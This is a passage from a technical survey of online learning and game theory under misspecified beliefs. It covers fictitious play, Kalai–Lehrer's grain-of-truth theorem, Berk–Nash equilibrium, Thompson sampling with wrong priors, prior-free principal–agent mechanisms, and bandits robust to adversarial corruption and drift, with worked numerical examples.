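The general version allows unbounded density ratios. For example, Nature might choose a centre c in [0,1] and draw contexts with density proportional to 1/√|x − c|. The density is infinite at c, and because c can be anywhere in the interval, no base measure makes this family smoothed for any σ > 0. But a set of total length a has probability at most √(2a), so the family satisfies the general condition with a uniform μ_0. A set that covers 1% of the interval, for instance, has probability at most about 14%.

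The proof that the condition is necessary uses the halving attack again. If a family violates it, there are infinitely many non-overlapping sets and some ε > 0 such that Nature can give any one of them probability at least ε. Nature orders the sets like the fractions on a line, with another set between any two, and treats them as the contexts for a class of thresholds. It then plays the halving sequence on the sets. At least a fraction ε of the rounds are useful to Nature, so the Player makes on the order of εT mistakes. One class of VC dimension 1 is therefore enough to defeat every algorithm, even if a rule in the class fits all the labels.

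The condition is also sufficient. Blanchard and colleagues adapt ERM and R-Cover to generalised smoothness and obtain regret bounds that depend on the VC dimension and on ρ. The Player does not need to know U, μ_0 or ρ. Therefore, if a family permits learning in the weakest sense, where some rule fits all the labels and the average loss only has to vanish eventually, it also permits learning with arbitrary labels at a guaranteed speed.

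A Player who does know U can obtain sharper bounds from the fragmentation number, which is the largest number of non-overlapping regions that can each receive a given probability ε under some distribution in U. For a smoothed adversary, this number is at most 1/(σε), by the same argument that limits new territory for R-Cover, so the limit is 100 regions when σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. In the example with centre c, each region must have a length of at least ε²/2, so the limit is 200 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01, the limits are 1,000 and 20,000, so the movable centre gives Nature much more room for attacks that use only a small share of the rounds.

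## Wrong prior beliefs that play does not correct

A Player can also be wrong about how its opponent chooses moves, and playing more rounds does not always reveal the error. In matching pennies, each side shows heads or tails. The Player wins if the coins match (loss 0) and loses if they differ (loss 1).

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, the Player picks the best action against the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. This is a form of belief learning, which *Belief Learning* describes as each player forecasting the opponent's behaviour from the history and optimising against the forecast. In effect, the Player believes that the opponent tosses the same biased coin in every round. If the Player starts with a uniform prior over the bias and has seen h heads in n rounds, it expects heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), so it bets on whichever side has come up more often.

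This amounts to empirical risk minimisation with two rules, and it fails in the same way against an opponent who can predict each choice. If the Player breaks ties with heads, the opponent alternates between tails and heads and wins every round. The Player would have lost only half the rounds by always playing heads, so the regret after T rounds is T/2, or 5,000 after 10,000 rounds.

The Player correctly estimates that half of the opponent's moves are heads, but wrongly believes that the moves are independent. Counting heads can never reveal this error. The Player expects to lose half of all rounds but loses all of them, and doesn't use the difference to correct the belief.

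Hedge uses the same counts, but with its learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, a lead of one for tails raises its probability of playing tails only from 50% to 50.6%. Its expected regret is therefore still at most 59, which is of order √T rather than T.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

A broader belief than the coin model might do better. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who know their own payoffs, hold beliefs about their opponents' strategies for the entire infinite game, and maximise their expected discounted payoff. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

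In the two-player version, Kalai and Lehrer call the requirement a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses. Even a tiny grain is enough for prediction. Let w be the weight that the Player's belief gives to the true strategy. The belief then gives any sequence of moves at least w times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence.

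This logarithm is a sum with one term per round. The expected value of each term, given the past, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution P of the next move and the forecast Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all moves x.

Pinsker's inequality states that TV² ≤ D/2, so the expected sum of squared TV errors is at most ½ ln(1/w). For w = 0.001, this is about 3.45. The expected number of rounds in which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 345, even in an infinite game.

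The coin model has no such grain of truth. The opponent was certain to alternate, but the model gives 20 alternating moves a probability of one in 3.9 million, and that probability roughly halves with each further move.

The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which requires the belief to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under actual play. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that this condition is harmless in a finite game, where it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. The condition is more demanding in an infinite game because it also covers events that nobody can observe in finite time.

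Forecasts can become accurate even when the condition fails. If the opponent tosses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the long-run share of heads is certain to be exactly 60%. A uniform prior over the bias gives this event probability zero, yet the forecasts still converge to 60%.

### Nachbar's objection

The opponent chooses its strategy by optimising against its own beliefs, so the true strategy is not fixed and may lie outside what the Player considered possible.

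Matching pennies shows how this can happen. Whatever the Player believes, it bets in each round on the move it thinks more likely, with a fixed rule for ties, and the opponent's strategy is to always show the other side. The Player then gives the opponent's actual move a probability of at most ½ in every round, so it gives the first T moves a probability of at most 2^(−T). If the belief gave this strategy weight w, that probability would be at least w. So w ≤ 2^(−T) for every T, which means w = 0. No belief can therefore contain a grain of truth, meaning a positive weight, about the strategy that exploits it, and adding more strategies to the prior only changes which strategy exploits the Player.

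That opponent is unusually well informed, but *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that ordinary optimising players can run into the same trouble. In many infinitely repeated games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition that Nachbar calls neutrality, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. For example, suppose both players consider every strategy that depends on at most the last ten rounds, and no others. Studying the whole history usually helps a player find out which of these the opponent is using. A best response therefore tends to depend on more than the last ten rounds, so each player uses a strategy that the other had ruled out.

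*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) shows that, in a large class of games, no beliefs are at once diverse, able to learn the strategies they allow for, and consistent with the players' own best responses. This generalises an objection to the earlier hope, described in a working paper by Nachbar, that sufficiently cautious beliefs would always lead to accurate prediction. If they did, Kalai and Lehrer's result would make Nash equilibrium a necessary outcome of optimisation.

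*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that this requirement is too strong. For play to converge to a Nash equilibrium, players only have to be able to learn optimal play, not everything an opponent might do. Beliefs can meet this condition in many of the games covered by Nachbar's result, including coordination games, where both sides gain by matching. The convergence theorem therefore still applies to some games, but a player still needs a prior that suits the game and the opponent. Hedge achieves the more modest goal of low regret without a prior over strategies.

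### Where a wrong belief settles

If the prior excludes the truth, the posterior still usually settles somewhere. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, for independent data and under regularity conditions, it concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution P. The reason is that the posterior odds of model Q over model Q′ grow like

e^(n · [D(P‖Q′) − D(P‖Q)])

after n observations. The Player becomes almost certain of the closest model, however poor it is.

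KL divergence may rank models differently from TV or from the Player's losses. Suppose an accident happens in 1% of rounds and costs 1, while insurance costs 0.1 per round. The Player considers one model in which accidents never happen and another in which they happen in 20% of rounds. The first model has a TV of only 0.01 from the truth and correctly leads the Player not to insure. But after the first accident, its posterior probability is zero. From then on, the Player believes the 20% model and buys insurance in every round, losing on average 0.09 per round more than necessary.

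A tiny change in the prior can prevent this. If the first model gave an accident a probability of one in a million per round instead of zero, its divergence from the truth would be 0.08, compared with 0.18 for the 20% model. If both models started with equal probability, the posterior odds after 100 rounds with one accident would be about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the first model.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

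In a game, the Player's actions can influence the data, and therefore which model is closest. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 to describe where such a process can come to rest. It has two requirements:

- Each player's strategy is optimal given that player's belief.
- Each belief gives weight only to those of the player's models that are closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution of outcomes that the actual strategies produce.

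If the players' models include the truth and their play reveals it, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo show that when the players' models are wrong, under certain conditions, if play settles down, it does so at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, though it may never settle.

For example, suppose a single seller's customers buy at price p with probability 1 − 0.5p, so the best price is 1 and earns 0.50 per customer. The seller wrongly assumes the slope is 0.25 and estimates only the intercept a in the model a − 0.25p. Under this model, the best price is 2a. In equilibrium, the model must also predict sales correctly at that price, so a = 2/3 and the price is 1.33.

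At this price, one customer in three buys, exactly as the seller expects, and the seller earns 0.44. The seller believes that a price of 1 would earn only 0.42. Further sales at 1.33 cannot correct this belief, because they contain no information about demand at other prices. Only a seller who was prepared to doubt the assumed slope would discover the error by trying a different price.

### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

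When a prior is only slightly wrong, the reward lost depends on how long the game lasts. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies this for Thompson sampling, a popular method for bandit problems. The actions have unknown mean rewards, drawn once from a prior. In each round, the Player draws a set of mean rewards from its current posterior and plays the action with the highest mean reward in that draw.

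Let ε be the TV between the true prior and the one the Player uses, H the number of rounds, and B the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two actions. Using the wrong prior then changes the expected total reward by at most

2H² · ε · B.

The proof has three steps:

1. In any given situation, the probabilities of the actions under the two priors differ by no more than the TV between the two posteriors.
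2. A particular history can push the posteriors far apart, but averaged over the histories that occur under the true prior, their TV is at most 2ε.
3. Over H rounds, the two versions of the algorithm therefore behave differently with probability at most 2Hε. When they do, the difference costs at most BH.

For ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the bound is 0.2 for 10 rounds and 20 for 100 rounds. At 500 rounds it reaches 500, the most the Player could lose. In the approachability bound, a permanent TV error causes a total loss proportional to T, but here the loss can grow with T² because one different action changes what the Player learns and thus its later actions.

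A better proof could not remove the factor of H² from the upper bound. When there are many more actions than rounds and ε is far below 1/H, Simchowitz and colleagues construct two priors for which the loss is close to H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound for B = 1.

Simchowitz and colleagues note, however, that over a very long horizon the prior only needs to contain a grain of truth, since Bayesian algorithms should then converge to the optimal policy. Their bound is meant for short tasks, such as choosing the few recommendations a news site can make before a new visitor leaves.

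Sensitivity also depends on how the algorithm uses its posterior. If it takes k draws instead of one and plays the action with the highest value in any of them, the bound is k times as large. For a look-ahead method that simulates the next round, the bound is 1,380 times as large with six actions and ten samples at each of its two stages. If an algorithm always plays a certain action when the prior gives that action any chance of being best, an arbitrarily small change in the prior can alter its behaviour completely.

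A Player who faces many similar tasks can estimate the prior from earlier ones. For yes/no rewards whose means follow independent beta distributions, estimating the prior to within ε takes a number of tasks proportional to 1/ε². If the horizon H doubles, ε must fall to a quarter of its value to keep H²ε constant, which requires 16 times as many earlier tasks.

The estimate must also have the right form. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks with six actions and 10 rounds each, in which the mean rewards were strongly correlated within each of two groups of three actions. They compared a Player who learned both the average rewards and their correlations with one who learned only the averages and assumed independence. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the Player who learned the correlations performed nearly as well as one with the correct prior, while the Player who assumed independence levelled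 off at a much lower reward. Both soon did better than a Player who kept a fixed wrong prior.

### Mixing models instead of choosing one

When the Player's task is to forecast probabilities, it can limit the damage by refusing to commit to a single model. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, the loss is logarithmic, and the Player has two models, which always forecast yes with probability 10% and 90%. The outcomes may follow neither. The table compares three ways of forecasting over 10,000 rounds:

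| Forecast | Regret against the better model |
|---|---|
| The model with the lowest past loss | up to 10,986 or more |
| A model picked at random by Hedge | at most 129 |
| The average of both models, weighted by past performance | at most 0.69 |

The first row is matching pennies again. Nature produces whichever outcome the chosen model gives low probability, so the Player loses 2.30 per round, while the better of the two models loses at most 1.20. In the last row, the Player averages the models, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average gives every sequence of outcomes at least half the probability that the better model gives it, so its regret is at most ln 2 however long the game lasts. This is the grain-of-truth calculation with the better model in place of the truth, so it holds even when both models are wrong.

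*On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Marsden, Duchi and Valiant, 2021) studies the same choice for models with d continuous parameters. A forecast is proper if it comes from a single member of the model family and improper otherwise, as most averages of members are. The outcomes are independent draws from a distribution whose total variation distance from some member of the family is at most γ. Regret is the loss beyond that of the best member of the family, so it excludes the loss that member incurs because the family is wrong.

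For a broad class of problems, they show that proper forecasts can have regret of order at least √(γn) after n rounds. How long this lasts depends on the model. In logistic regression, the model computes a score from the context and turns it into a probability. If scores can range from −W to W, with W at least 1, the lower bound on regret is of order

min( √(γWn), e^(2W/5) ).

With γ = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the square-root rate applies for about 1,100 rounds if W = 5, but for 44 million if W = 20. At a score of 20, the predicted chance of the other outcome is two in a billion, so the problem is worst for models that can be extremely confident. Linear regression largely avoids the problem, because its excess loss per forecast can fall like 1/n even under misspecification. But with some alternatives to the logarithmic loss, proper forecasts can never reach the 1/n rate if γ is above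 zero.

Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm extends the weighted average to infinitely many models. It weights each parameter value by e^(−η × its past loss) and averages the forecasts. For the logarithmic loss, η = 1 and the weights are again the Bayesian posterior. Its regret is of order d ln n for every sequence of contexts and outcomes, so the guarantee doesn't depend on γ. The constants matter in shorter games. With 10 parameters, γ = 0.01 and W = 20, the lower bound for proper forecasts exceeds the upper bound for aggregation only after a few million rounds.

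Averaging protects the Player from choosing badly within the family of models, but it does not help if the family omits the true distribution. Marsden and colleagues prove that, for independent data and a well-behaved loss, the weights concentrate around the best-fitting parameter and the average forecast converges to that of a single model. The Player therefore eventually ends up at the same wrong model as in Berk's theorem. The method also requires a loss that rewards intermediate forecasts. In matching pennies, the Player has to show one side of the coin, so it can randomise between the sides but cannot play an average of them.

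### Principal and agent without a common prior

Wrong beliefs can do more harm when the Player has to predict how someone else will react to the same uncertainty. In a principal–agent game, the principal announces a policy, the agent responds, and both players' payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world. Economists usually assume a common prior, meaning that both players know the distribution of the state and each knows that the other knows it.

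*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) uses the example of a drug company that designs a clinical trial for a regulator. The company wants approval for every drug, while the regulator wants to approve only good ones. Both believe that one drug in three is good. Without a trial, the regulator approves nothing, and with a fully accurate trial it approves a third of the drugs. The company's best trial recommends approval for all good drugs and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then good with probability exactly ½, so the regulator does no worse by approving it than by rejecting it, and two thirds of all drugs pass.

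This result is sensitive to the regulator's prior belief. If the regulator thinks that only 30% of drugs are good, a recommendation raises the probability to just 46%. The regulator then rejects every drug, so a disagreement of about three percentage points cuts the company's success rate from 67% to zero. A trial that recommends only 40% of the bad drugs would convince a regulator with either belief and still get 60% of drugs approved.

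Camara and colleagues do not assume a common prior and let Nature choose the states freely over T rounds. In each round, the principal uses past states to make a forecast, with forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, and treats it as a common prior. The principal then chooses a policy that does well even if the agent's response is slightly worse than optimal. The policy depends on past states but not on the agent's past responses, so the agent cannot get a better policy in later rounds by responding badly now.

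The goal is low policy regret. Unlike ordinary regret, policy regret accounts for how the agent would have reacted if the principal had used a different fixed policy throughout. Camara and colleagues show that no mechanism can achieve low policy regret against every possible agent, or even against every agent who has low regret relative to fixed responses.

The reason is that an agent with secret information can use it selectively. Suppose 40% of drugs are good, the regulator secretly knows which, and the company can choose between two equally uninformative trials. Rejecting everything is correct in 60% of cases, as good as the best fixed response. The regulator could reject everything under one trial but, under the other, approve all the good drugs and half of the bad ones, which is correct in 70% of cases. The regulator has no regret against a fixed response in either case, but the company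 gets 0% or 70% of its drugs approved depending on which trial it chooses, which should not matter.

Camara and colleagues exclude such behaviour by requiring low counterfactual internal regret. An agent whose responses to one policy reveal useful information must also use that information under the other policies. The regulator who rejects everything fails this test, because it would be right 10 percentage points more often if it followed the approvals it gives under the other trial.

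*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) weakens other parts of the framework. Its principal also recommends a response, and its forecasts need only be right on average in the rounds that lead to each combination of policy and response, rather than fully calibrated. This matters when there are many states. With a forecast grid of width 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the calibration term in Camara and colleagues' bound falls below 1 after about 160,000 rounds for two states, but only after about 6 × 10¹⁸ rounds for five. Collina and colleagues' bound depends linearly on the number of states.

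They also handle near-ties more directly. Suppose an employee produces an expected value of 0.8 by working, at a personal cost of 0.3, and 0.2 by shirking, at no cost. If the contract pays the employee half of the value, both options are equally attractive, and the employer earns 0.40 or 0.10 depending on how the employee breaks the tie. Paying 55% makes working better for the employee by 0.03, and the employer reliably earns 0.36. Under linear contracts like these, an employee with n actions has at most n − 1 tie points for each forecast, so a small raise can always move past a tie.

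With such stable contracts, the principal's average regret is of order T^(−1/8). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.1 after 100 million. Stable policies also exist when the state has only two values and the policy is a trial like the drug company's, but Collina and colleagues describe a game that has none.

The two approaches replace the common prior with these assumptions:

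| | Camara and colleagues | Collina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's competence | Low counterfactual internal regret | For each policy and recommendation, no gain from systematically replacing one response with another |
| Agent's information | No better than the principal's, or else a loss that does not vanish | Responses nearly unrelated to the state, given the policy and recommendation |
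| Near-ties | The agent's near-indifference must not cost the principal much | The same in general, but no assumption for linear contracts and two-state trials |

In both cases, the principal must also know the agent's payoffs, and both sides must see the state after each round. Collina and colleagues prove that the assumption about information is essential to their approach, because even in a simple game with linear contracts, competence alone does not guarantee the principal vanishing regret.

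These assumptions are weaker than a common prior, and an agent can satisfy the ones Collina and colleagues make just by following the recommendations. But the principal cannot fully check the assumptions from the record of play, because they also concern how the agent would have responded to policies the principal never used.

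## Data that mostly follow the assumed distribution: corruption and drift

An assumption about the data may be wrong in only a few rounds. A website that chooses which advertisement to show might assume that each one has a fixed click rate. This is roughly true of human visitors, but a competitor's bots can load an advertisement without clicking on it, which makes its click rate look lower than it is. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) uses this example to motivate a model between independent and adversarial losses.

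In each round, chance draws a clean loss ℓ′_t(k) for each of K actions from a fixed distribution. Nature sees the clean losses and the Player's probabilities, but not the action the Player is about to draw, and replaces the clean losses with corrupted ones, ℓ_t(k). The Player sees only the corrupted loss of the action it plays. The corruption budget C limits the total change:

Σ_t max over k of |ℓ_t(k) − ℓ′_t(k)| ≤ C.

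If C = 0, the losses are independent across rounds, and if C = T, Nature is unrestricted. The gap Δ_k is the difference in expected clean loss between action k and the best action.

### Misleading the Player early

Active arm elimination is a standard method for independent losses. The Player tries all remaining actions in turn and permanently drops an action once its average loss exceeds another's by more than 2√(ln T / n), where n is the number of times each action has been tried.

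Suppose the Player chooses between two actions for a million rounds. Each loss is 0 or 1, with an average of 0.4 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2. Without corruption, the Player drops action 2 after trying each action about 1,400 times, and its regret is about 280.

Now suppose Nature sets the loss to 1 whenever the Player tries action 1 and to 0 whenever it tries action 2. After 56 tries of each, the average losses differ by 1, which is just enough for the Player to drop action 1. The attack lasts 112 rounds but uses a budget of only about 67 on average, because many of the losses would have had those values anyway. All later data are clean, but the Player never tries action 1 again, so it loses 0.2 per round for the rest of the game, or about 200,000 in total.

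Methods that never drop an action can have a similar weakness. If the regret is of order (ln T)/Δ on independent losses, the Player can try the worse action only about (ln T)/Δ² times. The Player must then hardly try that action for long stretches, and Nature can make the better action look worse just before such a stretch.

### Multiplicative, additive and square-root dependence

A Player who knows C can widen its confidence margins by C/n, but it then learns more slowly even when no corruption occurs. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues avoids this by running about log₂ T copies of active arm elimination. The Player uses copy j with probability about 2^(−j), so that copy receives only about that share of the corruption. The copies used least often learn slowly but are therefore reliable, and when one of them drops an action, all faster copies drop it too. The Player does not need to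 know C, but the regret bound multiplies C by K and by the sum of 1/Δ_k over the worse actions.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaces this product with an additive term of order KC. Its algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an action. It divides the game into epochs of growing length and estimates each action's gap using only the previous epoch. It then plays an action with estimated gap Δ̂ a number of times proportional to 1/Δ̂², up to logarithmic factors. Nature has to corrupt a large part of a long epoch to mislead the Player in it, and the effect fades in later epochs.

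The Player can actually incur the factor K in this bound. Suppose the best action always has loss 0 and all others have loss 1. Nature uses its budget in one epoch of about C rounds to make all actions look equally bad. In the next epoch, the Player tries each of the K actions about C times, which adds about (K − 1)C to the regret. Gupta and colleagues can remove the factor if the Player knows the smallest gap, the expected reward of the best action, or C.

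In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) obtain a bound that grows with the square root of C. The table compares the three bounds for a million rounds and ten actions, nine of which have a gap of 0.2. It omits constants and some logarithms. H is the sum of 1/Δ_k over the worse actions, which is 45 here.

| Method | Term containing C | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | KCH | 45,600 | 451,000 | more than T |
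| Gupta and colleagues | KC | 1,600 | 10,600 | 101,000 |
| Zimmert and Seldin, corrupted losses | √(CH ln T) | 870 | 1,400 | 3,100 |
| Zimmert and Seldin, clean losses | √(CH ln T) + 2C | 1,100 | 3,400 | 23,000 |

The first two bounds hold with high probability, while Zimmert and Seldin bound the expected regret against a fixed action.

### Clean and corrupted losses

The last two rows differ because regret can be computed from either the clean or the corrupted losses. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, points out that the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C, since corruption can change the Player's total loss and the comparator's by up to C each.

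The appropriate version depends on what the corruption affects. Fake clicks distort the website's data, but the goal is to do well with real visitors, so the clean losses matter. If a storm slows a route for everyone who takes it, the changed travel times are the true losses.

Regret of order C is unavoidable when it is measured on the clean losses. Suppose one of two actions always has loss 0 and the other always has loss 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, Nature swaps the two losses with probability 1/2, which uses a budget of C on average. The actions then look identical, so the Player picks the wrong one in about half of these rounds and has a clean regret of about C. If Nature corrupts 1% of all rounds in this way, the clean regret grows in proportion to T, just as it can with a permanently misspecified distribution.

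If regret is measured on the corrupted losses, the same attack causes no expected regret against a fixed action, because both actions have an expected loss of ½ while it lasts. Nature can cause more regret by shrinking the gap Δ to a difference too small for the Player to detect. Doing this for n rounds uses nΔ of the corruption budget and, with full feedback and N rules, can cause regret of order √(n ln N). A budget of C lasts n = C/Δ rounds, so the regret is of order √(C ln N / Δ). Ito proves a lower bound of this order by reducing the gaps.

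The known bounds, without constants and for equal gaps Δ, are:

| Feedback | Losses counted | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Clean | (ln N)/Δ + C | the same |
| Full | Corrupted | (ln N)/Δ + √(C ln N / Δ) | the same |
| Bandit | Clean | (K ln T)/Δ + C | C |
| Bandit | Corrupted | (K ln T)/Δ + √(CK ln T / Δ) | K/Δ + √(CK/Δ) |

The first row is the main result of *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020). The upper bound in the third row follows from Zimmert and Seldin's bound and the difference of at most 2C. It removes the factor K from Gupta and colleagues' result, but only for expected regret.

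The square root also applies only to expected regret, where runs with negative regret can offset runs with positive regret. Lykouris and colleagues show that any method with expected regret of order (ln T)/Δ on independent losses has actual regret of order C in some corrupted game, with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. This holds even when regret is measured on the corrupted losses.

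Researchers have extended the corruption model to many other problems. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists versions for pairwise comparisons, several cooperating learners and linear losses, and adds one for cascading bandits, which model ranked lists.

Not knowing C can still be an obstacle in such extensions. In online inverse optimisation, the Player recommends actions and learns an expert's hidden goal from what the expert does instead. A round is corrupted if, by the expert's own standard, the expert's action is worse than the recommendation. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) proves a regret bound of 14dR + 6C for every T, where d is the dimension and R sets the scale of the problem. With d = 10, R = 1 and C = 100, the bound is 740. But C here is an upper limit that the Player must supply, so a cautious guess of 1,000 would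 raise the bound to 6,140 even if the expert made no mistakes. Whether the Player can do without such a limit is an open question.

### One algorithm for independent and adversarial losses

Earlier methods for bandits that worked in both settings often assumed independent losses, tested this assumption during play and switched permanently to an adversarial algorithm if the test failed. Tsallis-INF uses the same rule throughout. Let L̂_k be the total estimated loss of action k, computed by importance weighting. In round t, the Player chooses action k with probability

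p_t(k) = 4 / (η_t (L̂_k − x))², with η_t = 2/√t,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

If the losses are independent, L̂_k exceeds the best action's total by about Δ_k t, so p_t(k) is roughly 1/(Δ_k² t). Over T rounds, the learner therefore plays action k about (ln T)/Δ_k² times. Each play adds Δ_k to the regret, for a total of about (ln T)/Δ_k, which is the best possible rate for independent losses.

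The rule also limits the damage from an early attack. If Nature sets the losses of the two actions in the earlier example to 1 and 0 for 112 rounds, the Player afterwards still tries action 1 with probability about 0.7%. The estimates remain unbiased, so action 1 gains 0.2 per round on average and makes up the difference of 112 in about 560 rounds.

The proof uses one inequality for every kind of Nature. Up to smaller terms, the expected regret R satisfies

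R ≤ c · Σ √(p_t(k)/t), summed over all rounds t and actions k,

where c is 2 for the version above and p_t(k) stands for its expected value.

- If the losses are adversarial, the sum of √p_t(k) over the K actions is at most √K. Since the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T, this gives R ≤ 2c√(KT).
- If the losses are independent, R also equals the sum of Δ_k p_t(k). Writing R as 2R − R gives a sum of terms 2c√(p/t) − Δ_k p, one for each round and each worse action. Each term is at most c²/(Δ_k t), whatever p is, so R is at most about c²H ln T.
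- If Nature corrupts the losses, R is at least the sum of Δ_k p_t(k) minus 2C. Writing R as (1 + λ)R − λR, with λ between 0 and 1, gives a bound of about (c²H ln T)/λ + 2λC. When C is large, the best λ gives 2c√(2CH ln T), and this is where the square root comes from.

In the second and third steps, the sum must leave out the best action because it has no gap to offset its term. Zimmert and Seldin can leave out only one action, so they assume a single best action. Ito reports a later proof that allows several best actions.

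For the ten actions in the first table, Zimmert and Seldin's explicit bound is about 3,100 without corruption and 5,100 with C = 1,000. With C = 10,000, it would be 15,600, but the worst-case bound of 12,650 also applies and is tighter. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) reduces the logarithms. In this example, ln T = 13.8 drops to about 8.4 in the term without C and, for C = 1,000, to about 5.3 under the square root.

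The result for independent losses requires only that the gaps stay fixed, so all losses may rise or fall together from round to round. Zimmert and Seldin simulated such a case and found that Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to T, while Tsallis-INF's grew only logarithmically. However, they cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm can achieve both the optimal expected regret for independent losses and the optimal high-probability regret for adversarial ones.

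With full feedback, Hedge already performs well in both settings if its learning rate falls like 1/√t. Ito bounds its expected regret by

33 + (100 ln N)/Δ + 10√(C ln N / Δ).

With ten rules, a gap of 0.2 and C = 1,000, this is about 2,300 for any number of rounds. The worst-case bound for the same algorithm reaches 21,000 after 100 million rounds.

### Drift and the variation budget

Corruption budgets suit short disturbances, after which the old distribution returns. For lasting changes, Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi introduced the variation budget in 2014. If μ_t(k) is the expected loss of action k in round t, then

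V = Σ_t max over k of |μ_t(k) − μ_{t−1}(k)|.

The benchmark also changes from one fixed action to the best action in each round. The difference between the Player's performance and this benchmark is called dynamic regret.

A Player who knows V can restart EXP3 every L rounds. Each block adds at most 2√(KL ln K) to the regret against the best fixed action in that block. If the expected losses vary by V_j within block j, the best fixed action is at most 2V_j worse per round than the best action of each round. Adding up all blocks gives a dynamic regret of at most

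2T√(K ln K / L) + 2LV.

The best L is (T√(K ln K)/(2V))^(2/3), which gives dynamic regret of order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of actions, this is the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate of Besbes, Gur and Zeevi.

No method can achieve a better rate in general, because Nature can pick a new best action at random for each block and give it an advantage of about √(K/L), which is too small for the Player to detect reliably before the block ends.

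Two changes can rank in opposite order under the two budgets. For example, a game might last a million rounds and have two actions, with expected losses of 0.4 and 0.6. In the first case, the losses swap for 1,000 rounds and then swap back. In the second, they move at a steady rate throughout the game and end up swapped. C here measures changes in expected loss, as in Ito's definition.

| | Brief swap | Slow drift |
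|---|---|---|
| Variation budget V | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Corruption C, relative to any fixed distribution | 200 | at least 50,000 |
| Dynamic regret of the best fixed action | 200 | 50,000 |
| Bound for Tsallis-INF | 1,000 | 56,000 |
| Bound for restarted EXP3 | 31,000 | 25,000 |

The last two rows also refer to dynamic regret. After a brief swap, the Player's old data are still useful, so restarting wastes them. Under slow drift, the best fixed action is wrong for half of the game. C grows with every round that a change lasts, but V does not depend on the change's duration. So a Player who doesn't know which kind of change to expect cannot choose a method from the size of V alone.

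### Separating noise from movement

Neither budget measures how noisy the losses are. The stochastically extended adversary, which Sachs and colleagues introduced in *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2022), treats noise and movement separately. The Player picks a point x_t from a convex set, and Nature picks a distribution of convex loss functions. Chance then draws the loss function f_t from it. Let F_t be the average loss function under Nature's distribution. Two totals describe the difficulty of the game:

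- Noise is the sum over rounds of the expected squared distance between the gradients (slopes) of f_t and F_t.
- Movement is the sum of the squared distances between the gradients of F_t and F_{t−1}.

If Nature always uses the same distribution, movement is zero after the first round. If Nature picks each loss function directly, noise is zero and movement measures the adversarial part.

An optimistic algorithm uses the last gradient as a forecast of the next one. Its regret is at most on the order of the square root of the sum of squared forecast errors. Each error comes from the noise in the two rounds and the movement between them, so for linear losses the regret is at most of order √(total noise) + √(total movement). *Universal Online Learning with Gradient Variations* (2023) calls this link between forecast errors, noise and movement the key observation behind the results for smooth losses.

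In the two-action example with full feedback, x_t is the probability of action 1, and the gradient is the difference between the two losses. If the losses are independent and either 0 or 1, then in both cases the noise totals about 490,000 over a million rounds and the movement is below 1. The bound is therefore of order 700, almost all of it due to noise.

*Optimistic Online Mirror Descent for Bridging Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) defines this regret relative to one fixed decision. Under slow drift, that decision loses 50,000 more than the best action of each round, so a small bound doesn't mean that the Player keeps up with the change. *Parameter-free Algorithms for the Stochastically Extended Adversarial Model* (2025) develops methods that don't need tuning to unknown properties of the problem, so the Player needs to know less in advance.

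### Decision processes with a few adversarial steps

In a Markov decision process, the Player's actions also affect which state it faces next. The Player plays K episodes of H steps each. At each step, it sees the current state, chooses an action and suffers a loss, and then moves to the next state according to a transition probability. Both the losses and the transitions can deviate from an assumed model.

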